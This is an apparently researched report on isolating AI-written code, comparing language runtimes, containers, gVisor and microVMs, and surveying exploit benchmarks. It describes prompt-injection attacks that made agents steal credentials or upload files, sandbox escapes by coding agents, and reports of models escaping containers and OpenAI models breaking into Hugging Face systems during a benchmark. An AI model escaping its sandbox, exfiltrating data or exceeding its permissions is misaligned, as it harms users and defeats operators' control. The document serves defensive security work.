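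*Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) demonstrated such an attack on Workers, which leaked only about 120 bits an hour, and proposed moving suspicious programs into separate processes. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues reached up to 12 bits a second, 360 times as fast, on Cloudflare's production service. At that speed they could steal a login token from another Worker they had set up themselves. Cloudflare had prevented programs from timing their own work and had deployed a detector, but neither stopped the attack.

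Cloudflare took part in the research and found no sign that anyone had used the attack. It responded by improving the detector and deploying the V8 sandbox and memory protection keys. Browser makers had already stopped trying to prevent Spectre within one process and moved websites into separate processes. Separate processes do not eliminate Spectre either, but they let Cloudflare use defences that kernels and processor makers already provide.

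### Interpreters that have to ask

PyPy, an alternative to CPython, has a sandboxed version that can run almost any Python code without giving it access to the operating system. The interpreter runs in a separate process and makes no system calls except to exchange messages with an outside controller. When a script tries to open a file, the interpreter sends the request to the controller and waits. The controller can refuse or return a made-up file from a made-up folder.

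This avoids the problem of forbidden names. It doesn't matter how a script reaches the `open` function, because the function can only send a request. pysandbox, by contrast, had to prevent the script from reaching the function at all.

The sandbox depends on the controller and on the tools that generate PyPy's C code. According to PyPy's documentation, the generated code should have no memory-safety bugs if those tools are correct, and it includes extra checks in case they are not. Stinner agreed that this design looked better than his own, but pointed out that people still used CPython and needed security there.

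The guest cannot use most built-in modules outside the core language, and some ordinary file operations stop the program. A more serious problem today is that the documented version is old and unmaintained, and its developers tested it with Python 2. Few people have a reason to attack it now, so the lack of well-known escapes is weak evidence that it is secure.

Monty is a much newer attempt at the same idea. Pydantic, a company known for its Python data-validation library, wrote it in Rust specifically to run model-written code. It supports a subset of Python and contains no part of CPython. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that a script can read the clock and obtain random numbers but needs permission for any other access to the host. Monty has no function for opening a socket or starting a program, so these functions don't need to be blocked.

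The developer can open three routes to the host:

- functions that run on the host
- objects in wrappers that list the permitted attributes and methods
- chosen folders or a substitute filesystem

By default, the wrappers permit nothing. If a permitted method returns another host object, the call fails unless the developer has chosen a policy for that object. This prevents the chains of links between objects that defeated many Python sandboxes. Monty's scripts handle Monty's own objects, whereas scripts in smolagents, which also had its own interpreter, handled CPython's. Pydantic warns that Monty "cannot guarantee that what you handed it is safe". For example, if a developer supplies a function that reads any file by name, Monty will let scripts use it.

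Pydantic tested Monty in spring 2026 by offering $5,000 to anyone who could escape it and retrieve a secret. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs did so in less than 48 hours. According to Pydantic, the cause was a use-after-free bug, in which Monty's garbage collector could free a list that a sort was still using. An attacker could exploit the bug because a small section of the Rust code had the language's usual safety checks switched off. With those checks on, the same error would probably have caused a crash instead.

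Another participant, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE, found a weakness in the contest's substitute filesystem, but it did not lead to an escape. Pydantic's developer traced a related problem to an interface "so bad" that he had misused it himself. Although the capabilities were carefully designed, what the host supplied still failed to enforce the policy.

Pydantic fixed these problems and ran a second round from the end of May, which produced no escape, according to its *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*. Pydantic also moved Monty into a separate worker process. The worker starts with none of the host's environment variables, and the host treats its messages as untrusted. A third round ran through August with a bounty of up to $20,000.

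The contests are useful evidence, but the almost 1.5 million requests in round one are less impressive than they look, because they came from about 650 internet addresses and an automated search can send thousands of similar requests. *monty 0.0.21*, a later release of the core interpreter, was still labeled experimental.

The following table compares the five designs:

| Design | What has to be free of exploitable faults | What the guest gives up |
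|---|---|---|
| Hardened JavaScript | JavaScript engine, locking code, objects the host supplies | Changing built-in objects; any access the host has not supplied |
| WebAssembly | Compiler, runtime, imported functions | Direct use of host objects and memory |
| Workers isolates | V8 and the processor between customers; the kernel and local services around them | Native code, threads, local files, accurate time |
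| PyPy sandbox | Code generators and controller | Many built-in modules and some file operations |
| Monty | Interpreter, unsafe Rust code, whatever the host supplies; the kernel if an attacker controls the worker | Much of Python, and all third-party packages |

### What an operating system cannot do

Suppose a customer asks the model to correct misspelled city names in a spreadsheet without changing the prices. The kernel can allow or block writes to the file by the script's process, but it can't distinguish city names from prices. The host could instead give the script a function that changes only the city column, and perhaps only a hundred cells at a time.

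A developer could filter the web requests a script sends to outside services, but the filter would have to handle every variation of every request. Varda and colleagues argue that it is easier to write a small interface containing only the permitted actions. The developer still has to get those actions right, but there are fewer of them than there are possible requests.

A runtime can also hide features of the machine that a kernel cannot easily hide from native programs. For example, a kernel cannot stop a native program from using a processor instruction that is useful in Spectre attacks. Cloudflare avoids this problem by not accepting native programs. Monty can save a script's state while the script waits for a person to approve an action, then resume the script later, even on another machine.

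Speed is the most obvious advantage. Pydantic's *Monty* reports 0.8 milliseconds to get a fresh Monty sandbox and 195 milliseconds for a local Docker container. The comparison favors Monty because it draws on a pool of workers already running, while the container starts from scratch. Even so, the difference matters if a product runs a short script for every question a user asks.

Some work needs a full operating system regardless of speed. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, a page about the hosted version, recommends a container or virtual machine for coding agents that install packages or run build tools.

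### Two problems and one spreadsheet

In 2010, while developing pysandbox, Stinner divided sandboxing into two problems. The first was protecting the operating system's resources, such as files and the network. The second was protecting objects inside the Python process, for example by giving confined code a read-only view of them. He thought an OS sandbox could not solve the second problem and pysandbox could not completely solve the first.

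The spreadsheet example suggests that he was right about code inside the application's process, but that much of the second problem disappears when the code moves out:

| What needs protection | Script in the application's process | Script in its own restricted process |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers' files | The language has to block access, because the application itself needs them | The kernel blocks access |
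| The API key in memory | The language has to hide it | The key is not there |
| The other columns | The language has to offer a view of one column | The application sends only one column |
| Prices, when the script may edit cities | The host's function has to check each change | The host's function has to check each change |

The script needs only a copy of the numbers to add up a column. The application can send that copy to another process, so the two processes share no objects that need protection. OS-level isolation alone can confine the script for this job.

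Editing the cities is different because, wherever the script runs, somebody has to decide which changes it may make, and that decision involves cells and columns rather than files. This part of Stinner's second problem remains. But the code that makes the decision can stay with the application, in a separate process from the script, as it does in Monty and the PyPy sandbox. So the need for object-level rules is not a reason to run the script and the application in the same process.

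### Better design or less scrutiny?

The better designs start the guest with almost no authority and make the host add each permission. If a developer forgets one, the script usually fails because it lacks a function it needs. In a retrofitted sandbox, forgetting a restriction gives the script authority it should not have, as happened with Debian's version of Redis.

The kinds of failure support this explanation. Most of the Python escapes and many of the vm2 escapes began with a permitted object or function that led to something more powerful. By contrast, the critical Wasmtime flaws were compiler errors, the winning attack on Monty used a memory-safety bug, and the Spectre attack on Workers exploited the processor. Exceptions include the hole in Hardened JavaScript and the faulty filesystem in Monty's contest. But if there had been an easy path in Monty from a permitted object to something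 more powerful, its attackers would surely have used that instead of a difficult memory-safety bug.

The number of failures is much weaker evidence. A short list of known flaws can reflect limited searching as well as good design, as the AI search of Wasmtime showed. Scrutiny may also have made some parts stronger. The critical flaws of April 2026 did not affect Cranelift on x86-64, the combination that had received the most scrutiny, though one of the October flaws did affect that combination in older versions.

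The evidence supports the claim that deliberate permissions prevent many policy failures, but it does not show that these runtimes have few implementation failures or are harder to escape than a well-configured container.

Their developers and users have not relied on the language alone either. Cloudflare restricts the process around its isolates, and Pydantic moved Monty into a subprocess after the first contest. In *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) ran Monty inside WebAssembly, another language-level sandbox. Prefect, a company that uses Monty in its own product, helped pay for the second bounty. It explained on Pydantic's website that when Monty runs inside an application's own process, "a sandbox escape is a host compromise".

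## Isolation by the operating system and the hypervisor

Moving an interpreter into its own process helps only if the kernel gives that process less access than the application has. n8n's internal runners didn't meet this condition because they shared n8n's user account. Kernels and hypervisors can restrict access in several ways. These are easiest to compare if we assume that the language-level restrictions have already failed completely and an attacker can run any machine code inside the process.

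### From a user account to a virtual machine

The oldest limit is a separate user account. The kernel records an owner for every file and process, and normally lets one process inspect another's memory only if the same user owns both. If the spreadsheet script runs under its own account, it cannot open the other customers' files or read the API key in the application's memory. It can still read files open to every account, connect to the network and start the machine's ordinary programs.

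seccomp, a Linux feature, takes away system calls. A program gives the kernel a set of rules before the untrusted code starts, and the kernel then checks every system call against them. The process cannot remove the rules, and any program it starts inherits them. It makes no difference how a script reached the `open` function, because seccomp checks the request itself. A process that already has its numbers and only needs to add them up can manage with very few calls.

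seccomp cannot tell one file from another, however. A call to open a file carries only the memory address where the file's name is stored, and the rules cannot look there. Even if they could, the process might change the name just after the check.

Landlock, which Linux gained in 2021, fills that gap. It lets a process give up access to all files except those in chosen folders. Newer versions can also limit network connections by port number, but not by destination. An application can use Landlock without administrator rights, and again the limits are permanent and pass to any program the process starts. They do not affect files that the process has already opened, so the application has to close any sensitive ones first.

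A namespace gives a group of processes a private version of something that processes normally share, such as the file tree, the network connections or the list of running programs. A process in its own namespaces cannot name the host's files. Forbidding names failed in Python, but here the kernel looks up the names in memory that the process cannot access. The process has no links into the kernel to follow and can only make requests, which the kernel can refuse.

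A container, such as a Docker container, combines several kernel features. A 2016 guide by NCC Group lists namespaces, control groups, reduced administrator powers and mandatory access control. Control groups cap the processor time and memory that a group of processes can use. Mandatory access control adds rules that ordinary users cannot override. *Security Assurance for Linux Containers*, from the US standards agency NIST, covers several of the same features. Every program in a container still makes its system calls to the host's kernel, so a fault in the kernel code behind any permitted call might let the program escape.

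gVisor, from Google, puts another kernel in between. It is an ordinary program, written in the memory-safe language Go, that handles the guest's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker has to take over gVisor first and then find a fault in the host's kernel that those remaining calls can reach.

A virtual machine gives the guest its own kernel. Modern processors have a mode in which the guest's kernel can manage its own programs but cannot access memory that the hypervisor has not assigned to it. An attacker who controls the guest's kernel therefore controls only the virtual machine. To escape it, they must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the processor, or the virtual disks, network cards and other devices that the guest uses.

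Firecracker, which Amazon built to run customers' short programs, offers only a few simple devices, which is why people call its guests microVMs. On Linux, a part of the host's kernel called KVM performs the hypervisor's main functions, and an ordinary program, in this case Firecracker, imitates the devices. Firecracker is written in Rust and runs with its own seccomp rules and, in the recommended set-up, its own namespaces and user account. An attacker who took it over would therefore control a process with very few privileges.

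```
container   guest program --> host kernel

gVisor      guest program --> gVisor --> host kernel (limited calls)

microVM     guest program --> guest kernel --> KVM and a few

imitation devices
```

All this protection adds delay. Pydantic measured 195 milliseconds for a local Docker container, which roughly indicates how long a container takes to start. In a 2019 study of gVisor, Young and colleagues found that simple system calls were 2.2 times slower than in an ordinary container, and that opening a file was 216 times slower in one configuration, though gVisor has changed a good deal since. In a 2020 paper on Firecracker, Agache and colleagues reported that a microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 megabytes of extra memory. These figures come from different years and machines, so small differences between them mean little.

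| Mechanism | What enforces the limit | What the guest still shares with the host | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Kernel's permission checks | Kernel, network, files open to everyone | Starting a process |
| seccomp | Kernel, at every system call | Kernel code behind the permitted calls | A very small delay per call |
| Landlock | Kernel, when a process opens a file or connection | Kernel, and anything the rules leave out | A very small delay per check |
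| Container | Kernel, as the container software sets it up | Kernel | About 0.2 seconds to start |
| gVisor | gVisor, then the host's kernel | Host's kernel, through limited calls | Slower system calls, especially for files |
| Full virtual machine | Processor and hypervisor | Hypervisor, imitation devices, hardware | Booting an operating system, and memory for it |
| Firecracker | Processor, KVM and Firecracker | The same, with fewer devices | Under 0.125 seconds, under 5 megabytes |

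Large cloud providers typically run customers' models and agents in microVMs or gVisor, according to Marchand and colleagues, while much open-source and local agent software uses standard Docker containers for speed and compatibility. Developers can also combine mechanisms. For example, a seccomp filter inside a virtual machine makes it harder to attack the guest's kernel, which an attacker may need to control before attacking the hypervisor.

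### The spreadsheet in three settings

Suppose an attacker plants instructions in the spreadsheet, the model writes a hostile script, and the script escapes Python's restrictions. What the attacker gains depends on where Python is running.

The company could run the script in the application's own process, restricted only by in-process rules. It could instead use a container with ordinary network access that holds only this customer's spreadsheet and the API key, which a developer passed in because an earlier version of the script needed it. Or it could use a microVM that holds the spreadsheet and nothing else of value, has no network connection, and exists only until the script finishes.

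| Setting | What an escape from the runtime yields | What still protects the other customers' files |
|---|---|---|
| In-process rules | Every customer's files, the API key, the network | Nothing |
| Container with the key and a network | One spreadsheet, the API key, and a way to send both out | The host's kernel and the container software |
| MicroVM without either | One spreadsheet, and the chance to return a wrong total | The processor, KVM, Firecracker and the limits on Firecracker's process |

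An attacker gains almost nothing by escaping Python's restrictions inside the microVM, because the script could already read the spreadsheet and return a false number without escaping.

Most of the improvement from the container to the microVM comes from leaving out the key and the network, which the company could also do with the container. The microVM itself helps in the right-hand column, because an attacker who wants the other customers' files can no longer attack the host's whole system-call interface. If the company can make only one change this week, it should remove the key.

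The company's application should read the script's answer as a number and reject anything else, which avoids the flaw that smolagents had in unpacking results. The company also has to delete the microVM after each script, since a hostile script could otherwise leave behind a program that reads the next customer's spreadsheet.

### Data and credentials inside the boundary

The kernel cannot keep a script from data the script needs. If the job is to summarise a confidential file, the sandbox has to contain that file, and code in the sandbox can copy the contents into any channel that leads out. The harm the code can do with the file then depends on those channels.

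The same holds for credentials. In February 2026, as part of a planned exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions but included a step that sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have helped, by keeping the credentials out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

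For its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store. The virtual machine gets a single-session token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

The kernel also can't detect whether a permitted edit is wrong, as with the misspelled city names, but some newer sandboxes can undo such edits. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, which saves only what has changed since the last snapshot and can return an agent's environment to an earlier state in less than 10 milliseconds. This can reverse mistakes, but it doesn't help when data has been stolen.

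### Configuration and timing

How strictly a container isolates code depends on its settings. Docker has a "privileged" mode that removes most of the restrictions, and a developer can also give a container a writable host folder or access to Docker's own control interface, often to make some tool work. Marchand and colleagues found that models readily escaped from containers with such settings. These mistakes are common in developers' tools and hurried prototypes, so tests of a well-configured container don't show how secure the average one is.

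Developers loosen settings that get in their way, much as they authorised extra imports in smolagents. A study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which Rashidi summarises, found that users often had to choose between unrestricted access and a workflow that kept stopping for approval.

The limits also have to be in force before the hostile material arrives. Claude Code used to read a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could contain commands. Rashidi lists two resulting flaws, one that ran a project's code too early and one that could leak the user's Anthropic API key. In both cases the operating system worked correctly, but no restrictions had been set yet. Anthropic fixed the flaws in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65.

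### Files that trusted programs act on

A coding agent's job is to write files that other programs will use, so it is much harder to confine than the spreadsheet script, which returns one number.

In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven findings about four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, explain that the agent almost never had to break its sandbox, because a trusted program outside later acted on something the agent was allowed to write. The findings fall into four groups:

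- Three findings in Cursor and one in Antigravity concerned project files that the editor or its extensions treated as instructions and ran outside the sandbox.
- Codex approved a command as safe because of its name, although the command's options could change what it did.
- Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox and has more authority than the agent.
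- Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed everything that its rules did not forbid, and the rules had gaps.

Pillar lists fixes for five of the seven. Google accepted the two reports on Antigravity as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit.

The last finding is the familiar denylist problem in rules that the operating system enforces. The kernel applied those rules faithfully, but moving the check outside the process did not remove the need for their author to know about every dangerous feature of macOS. Lists of forbidden commands have the same problem. In one study that Rashidi describes, a model looked for ways around 1,709 such lists that researchers had collected from GitHub, and between 69.0% and 98.6% of them proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

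Daniel Vaughan (2026) counts four research teams that published working attacks on coding agents within about ten days that month, all of which exploited the gap between the sandbox and the trusted tools around it.

Cohen and colleagues propose treating such files as sensitive and, where possible, running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. For example, if an agent writes a project's tests, the tests should run in the agent's sandbox too. But somebody eventually wants to use the code outside the sandbox, and then the only protection is whatever review the code gets first.

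### Network filters

Many sandboxes allow some network access because the code has to install packages or contact a service. A filter then decides which destinations the code may reach. In October 2026, the security company AIR reported that a flaw in the filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code, could let an agent pass data to an outside server through an approved one. At the time, the flaw had no fix and there were no known attacks (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

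Cowork had a related problem, even though its filter matched addresses correctly. Its virtual machine needs to contact Anthropic's own service, so that address was on the allowlist. Outside researchers showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic now requires every request from the virtual machine to the service to carry the session's own token.

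Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry gives access to every function behind the address, including those the entry's author never considered. String formatting caused the same problem in Python sandboxes. A web service may offer hundreds of functions, and its owner can add more at any time without telling the people who allowlisted it.

This is why removing network access is much better than filtering it. The spreadsheet script doesn't need a network, but a coding agent that installs packages usually does. A developer could avoid this by downloading the packages beforehand.

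### Official guidance

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents that act with little supervision, after several incidents in which AI systems had taken unauthorised actions. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants agents to always run in sandboxes, with network access denied by default where possible. For especially risky work, it recommends a disconnected environment that already contains the necessary tools and information.

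The NCSC also warns that an agent may find and exploit weaknesses in its own sandbox, so it advises several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. Its scale for computing environments runs from a machine shared with other work, with no isolation, to dedicated hardware. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, reads the advice to mean that a single layer is not enough when the stakes are high. On that reading, an ordinary container alone would be insufficient for high-stakes work.

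NVIDIA's guidance for coding agents recommends virtualisation, such as a microVM or a full virtual machine, so that the sandbox does not share a kernel with the host. It also advises against leaving secrets in the agent's environment. The preference for hypervisors long predates coding agents. In 2014 the NCSC's predecessor issued the UK government's *Cloud Security Guidance Separation*, which is no longer in force. The guidance observed that cloud providers typically used a hypervisor, or sometimes separate hardware, to keep their customers apart.

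For the network, the NCSC describes four levels, which Heaton sets out:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only approved destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs the AI model.
4. It has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

These levels describe a whole agent, but the code a model writes can be isolated more strictly than the agent that requested it. The highest level looks expensive for a whole agent, since few companies can run a leading model on their own hardware. In the spreadsheet example, however, the application receives the script from the model and passes it to a microVM with no network, so the script gets the strictest isolation while the model can stay with an outside provider. The NCSC similarly advises organisations to run the agent, its supporting systems and the model separately where possible, according to Infosecurity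 Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

### What coding agents use

Anthropic's products use different mechanisms because they run in different places. Code that Claude writes in the ordinary chat product runs on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container that lasts for one session and has no access to the user's files. Claude Code runs on the user's machine. Its sandbox for shell commands uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or bubblewrap, a small Linux tool that sets up namespaces. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* also describes stronger isolation for Claude Code, up to a separate virtual machine. On a local machine, Codex also relies on the operating system to enforce its limits.

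Speed is one reason to prefer the lighter mechanisms on a programmer's laptop, where an agent may run hundreds of short commands in an hour. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as low-latency, while Cowork has to boot a full virtual machine.

The sandbox also replaced most permission requests, which were not working well as a control. Claude Code originally asked the user before it wrote files or ran commands. Users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. In a sandbox the agent can do most things without asking, and Anthropic reports that this cut the number of requests by 84%. Users may examine the remaining requests more carefully, but Anthropic does not report whether they do.

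Cowork is for office workers, who cannot be expected to judge a shell command, so Anthropic chose the strongest boundary for it. Shell commands and the code Claude writes run in a Linux virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen. The whole agent originally ran there too, so when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and could not report why. Anthropic then moved the agent to the host and left the code in the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the part on the host reads and writes files in connected folders, fetches web pages and runs local plugins, all under the application's own permission rules.

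Code still runs in the virtual machine, so Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, but some file access now depends on the application's rules instead of the hypervisor. In July 2026, researchers showed that Cowork could get past its limits and reach files on a Mac, and Anthropic partially mitigated the problem, according to Fadilpašić's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (2026).

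Isolation makes it harder for companies to monitor their staff's computers. Security software on the host cannot inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### The objection that kernels fail too

D'Aprano's objection that operating systems have exploitable bugs too still needs an answer, because containers have failed. In 2024 the maintainers of runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and many other tools, fixed a flaw that left a reference to a host folder open, so a specially made container could reach the host's files. The same kind of mistake, a forgotten reference, defeated the Python sandboxes. Rashidi counts the runc flaw among the weaknesses that agent sandboxes inherit. Marchand and colleagues note that surveys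 have catalogued more than 200 weaknesses across the software and hardware that containers depend on.

Code size does not favour the kernel either. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, although a given machine uses only a fraction of them. Stinner gave up on pysandbox because it relied on 126,000 lines of C. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines, far fewer than most programs of its kind, but Agache and colleagues counted another 120,000 in KVM. A microVM therefore relies on at least as much code as pysandbox did, even without counting the rest of the host's kernel.

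D'Aprano's point that an attacker can use only the operations on offer gives a better measure. A Python script holds live objects from the runtime it is attacking and can combine their operations in endless ways. A process in a container can make a few hundred different system calls, and seccomp can reduce these to a short list. A guest in a microVM can send plain data to a handful of simple devices. No objects cross the boundary in either case, so nobody has to work out where a chain of references between objects might lead.

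Removing features made pysandbox almost useless, but the spreadsheet script would still work without access to most system calls or an emulated graphics card. A developer can therefore shrink an OS-level boundary considerably and still let the model write ordinary Python.

The few recorded failures are consistent with the view that breaking through a kernel or hypervisor is harder than going around it. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor had been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it had built itself. Pillar's researchers mostly went around the sandboxes they tested. But an attacker who can go around a sandbox has little reason to try breaking through it, so these cases do not show how long a kernel or hypervisor would hold if the easy routes were closed.

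Linux's developers try hard not to break existing programs, so a kernel fix seldom changes which scripts work. Repairs to a language filter often remove a feature that some users need. Kernels also gain new features, as languages do. In 2019 Linux added a way for programs to queue requests in shared memory, where seccomp could not check them individually. But programs must set up the queue through new system calls, which a strict allowlist blocks until someone adds them, and Docker later blocked them by default.

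Someone still has to install the fixes. When a company rents microVMs from a cloud provider, the provider patches the hypervisor, and the company doesn't have to change its own code. A company that runs containers on its own servers has to update the kernel itself, which usually means restarting the machine. Until it does, every container on that machine is exposed to the same vulnerability.

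## Tests in which models attack language runtimes

Escaping from a language runtime requires finding a flaw and then writing a program that uses it to do what the sandbox should prevent. Public tests of AI models have mostly covered the second step, giving the model a bug and checking whether it can write a working attack. They have also mostly used memory-safety bugs in JavaScript engines, whereas most escapes from the Python sandboxes relied on permitted features. High scores on these tests are therefore less direct evidence about language-level restrictions than they first appear to be.

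### How a capture-the-flag test works

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, players prove that an attack worked by retrieving a secret string called the flag. The format suits tests of AI agents because a program can check the answer.

The model writes a command, a program called the harness runs it in a container, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on Google's V8 engine, gives every model the same six tools. One explains the task, one runs shell commands, three handle files and one submits an attempt for grading. Through the shell, the model can use debuggers and a full copy of V8's source code, which it can change and rebuild any number of times.

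An agent could go on indefinitely, so designers set a budget. Some limit tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that developers pay for. Others limit hours, or turns, each of which is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. The choice affects the results, because under a time limit a model gets fewer tries if its provider is slow that day. Lee and Brumley point to a roughly eightfold spread in turns between models in another benchmark, ExploitGym, which has a two-hour limit.

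*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) creates a new string, called a flag, for each target and stores it where an agent can read it only by running code with privileges the agent should not have. The agent submits the string it found, and a program compares it with the flag.

An agent can capture a flag without exploiting the bug it was given. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the supplied bug for only 120. For the other 90 it got in another way, often through a more useful flaw near the supplied one. Wang and colleagues therefore had two AI judges read the record of each successful attempt and decide which bug the agent had used. On 58 attempts that human experts had also assessed, one judge agreed with the experts every time and the other disagreed twice. Some agents have also looked for shortcuts outside the test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026),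 the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were running ExploitGym.

### Restricted interpreters as puzzles

CTF contests include puzzles, called jails (or pyjails if the language is Python), in which the player must escape a restricted interpreter. The player sends code to a server, which runs it under rules much like those of the early Python sandboxes. The server may reject certain words or characters, allow only very short programs, or remove most of the built-in functions. The flag is usually in a file that the code should not be able to read. Players rarely need a memory-safety bug, because the puzzle's author has left a route through the language's ordinary features.

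A jail puzzle closely resembles a product that runs model-written code behind a filter, so success rates on jails alone would be the most direct evidence of whether models can get past such filters. But the scores that model developers quote usually cover a suite of mixed puzzles, such as NYU CTF Bench, with 200 tasks, or Cybench, with 40.

Some of those overall scores have reached the maximum. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the general public, on 35 Cybench tasks, and it solved every one in all ten attempts. It must have solved any jails among them, but the total does not show how many there were. OpenAI has retired its internal CTF test because it had become too easy for its models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found that scores were already close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people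 first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5.

Even a separate score for jails would need careful interpretation. Every puzzle has a solution, and contestants often publish theirs afterwards, so a model may have seen it in training. A developer's filter may have a hole that nobody has described or, if the language is small enough, no hole at all.

### One bug in QuickJS

The security researcher Sean Heelan built agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked them to write exploits for a single bug in QuickJS, a compact JavaScript interpreter. He published the experiment in January 2026 in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*.

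The bug was a zero-day, unknown to QuickJS's maintainers, so the agents could not have read about an exploit for it. Another of Heelan's agents, also built on Opus 4.5, had found it in a separate step. The published results measure only the exploitation, not how often such a search succeeds.

Heelan set six scenarios with increasing protections. In some, the exploit had to start a shell, and in others it had to write a file or connect to an outside server. Some scenarios added constraints, such as that the exploit could not rely on knowing the state of the interpreter's memory beforehand. In most experiments, each model had ten runs, each limited to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

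The agents produced more than 40 distinct working exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most solutions took less than an hour.

The tests were checked automatically and were hard to cheat. When the goal was a shell, for example, the harness waited for a network connection that a shell command would make. QuickJS could not normally open connections or start programs, so the connection showed that the exploit had worked.

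In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write specified text to a specified location on disk. Several standard defences made it hard to run foreign code or redirect the program's own code, and a seccomp rule stopped the process from starting a shell. Heelan had also removed every QuickJS function for handling files or the operating system. The agent succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens, well beyond the usual limit. That run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents at once, so the total cost was closer to $150.

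Heelan cautions that QuickJS has at most about a tenth as much code as the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least that much simpler. Heelan also notes that the agents used known gaps in the defences, as human exploit writers usually do, and did not defeat any defence in a generally new way. The exploits they built by combining those gaps were new. The solution to the hardest scenario was new to Heelan, who suspected that some professionals knew it but had not written it down.

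### What removing the functions achieved

The QuickJS build in that last scenario takes the idea of forbidding names about as far as it can go. In the early Python sandboxes, a deleted function stayed in memory, and code reached it by another path. Heelan's build left out QuickJS's file functions entirely, just as the original Redis leaves out Lua's, so an ordinary script had no file function to call directly or reach through another object.

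GPT-5.2's exploit wrote the file anyway, because the kernel let the process write files. As with the use-after-free in Redis's Lua interpreter, an exploit that controlled the process's memory did not need the missing functions.

Removal still has some value, because the script would have been stuck without a memory-safety bug. But it protected the system only as long as nobody had an exploitable bug in the interpreter, and an agent had already found one.

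Throughout the scenario, the kernel prevented the agent from starting a shell. The goal was to write a file, which the kernel's rules allowed. If the rules had forbidden that too, the agent would have had to attack the kernel or fail.

Both larger benchmarks also use a version of d8, V8's small command-line test program, with functions for reading files removed. The removal is meant to stop agents from simply reading the flag, and neither benchmark counts it as a defence. Every success on V8 in the two benchmarks therefore came after such functions had been removed.

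### ExploitGym

Wang and colleagues collected 898 known vulnerabilities for ExploitGym: 520 in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but by default it does not get the fix. It has two hours to turn the input into an attack that runs code and retrieves the flag.

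In the main experiment, with the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases, GPT-5.5 in 120 and GPT-5.4 in 54. The other four models each succeeded in 15 or fewer.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful cases with defences on. For V8, they placed memory at random addresses and turned on the V8 sandbox, which keeps a corrupted reference inside one region of memory.

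| Model | V8 cases solved, defences off | Of those, solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 38 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 0 |
| The other four models, added together | 7 | 0 |

With both defences on, the best model exploited about 9% of the 185 V8 bugs. This probably understates what it could do. Some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit, each agent had only one attempt per case, and Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of all cases. In a version of the test with a six-hour limit, it was still solving new cases long after two hours, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after half an hour.

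All these cases start with a supplied bug, but Mythos Preview captured 69 flags through vulnerabilities it had not been given, which is some evidence that it can also find bugs. In a few cases, agents concluded that the supplied bug was useless and searched the program for another. Some of these finds may be less impressive than they look, because the targets are old versions of software and a model may already know their other bugs.

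### ExploitBench

ExploitBench has only 41 bugs, all in V8, and records in more detail how far the agent gets. The agent receives a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, but no input that triggers the bug. This is similar to the position of an attacker who reads V8's public fixes and targets users who have not yet installed them.

Lee and Brumley break an attack into 16 steps in five stages and check each step with a program. They keep V8's normal defences on, including the V8 sandbox. Each model had three 300-turn attempts at each bug. For each stage, the table counts the bugs on which the model completed at least one step, except that the last row counts only the bugs on which it achieved code execution.

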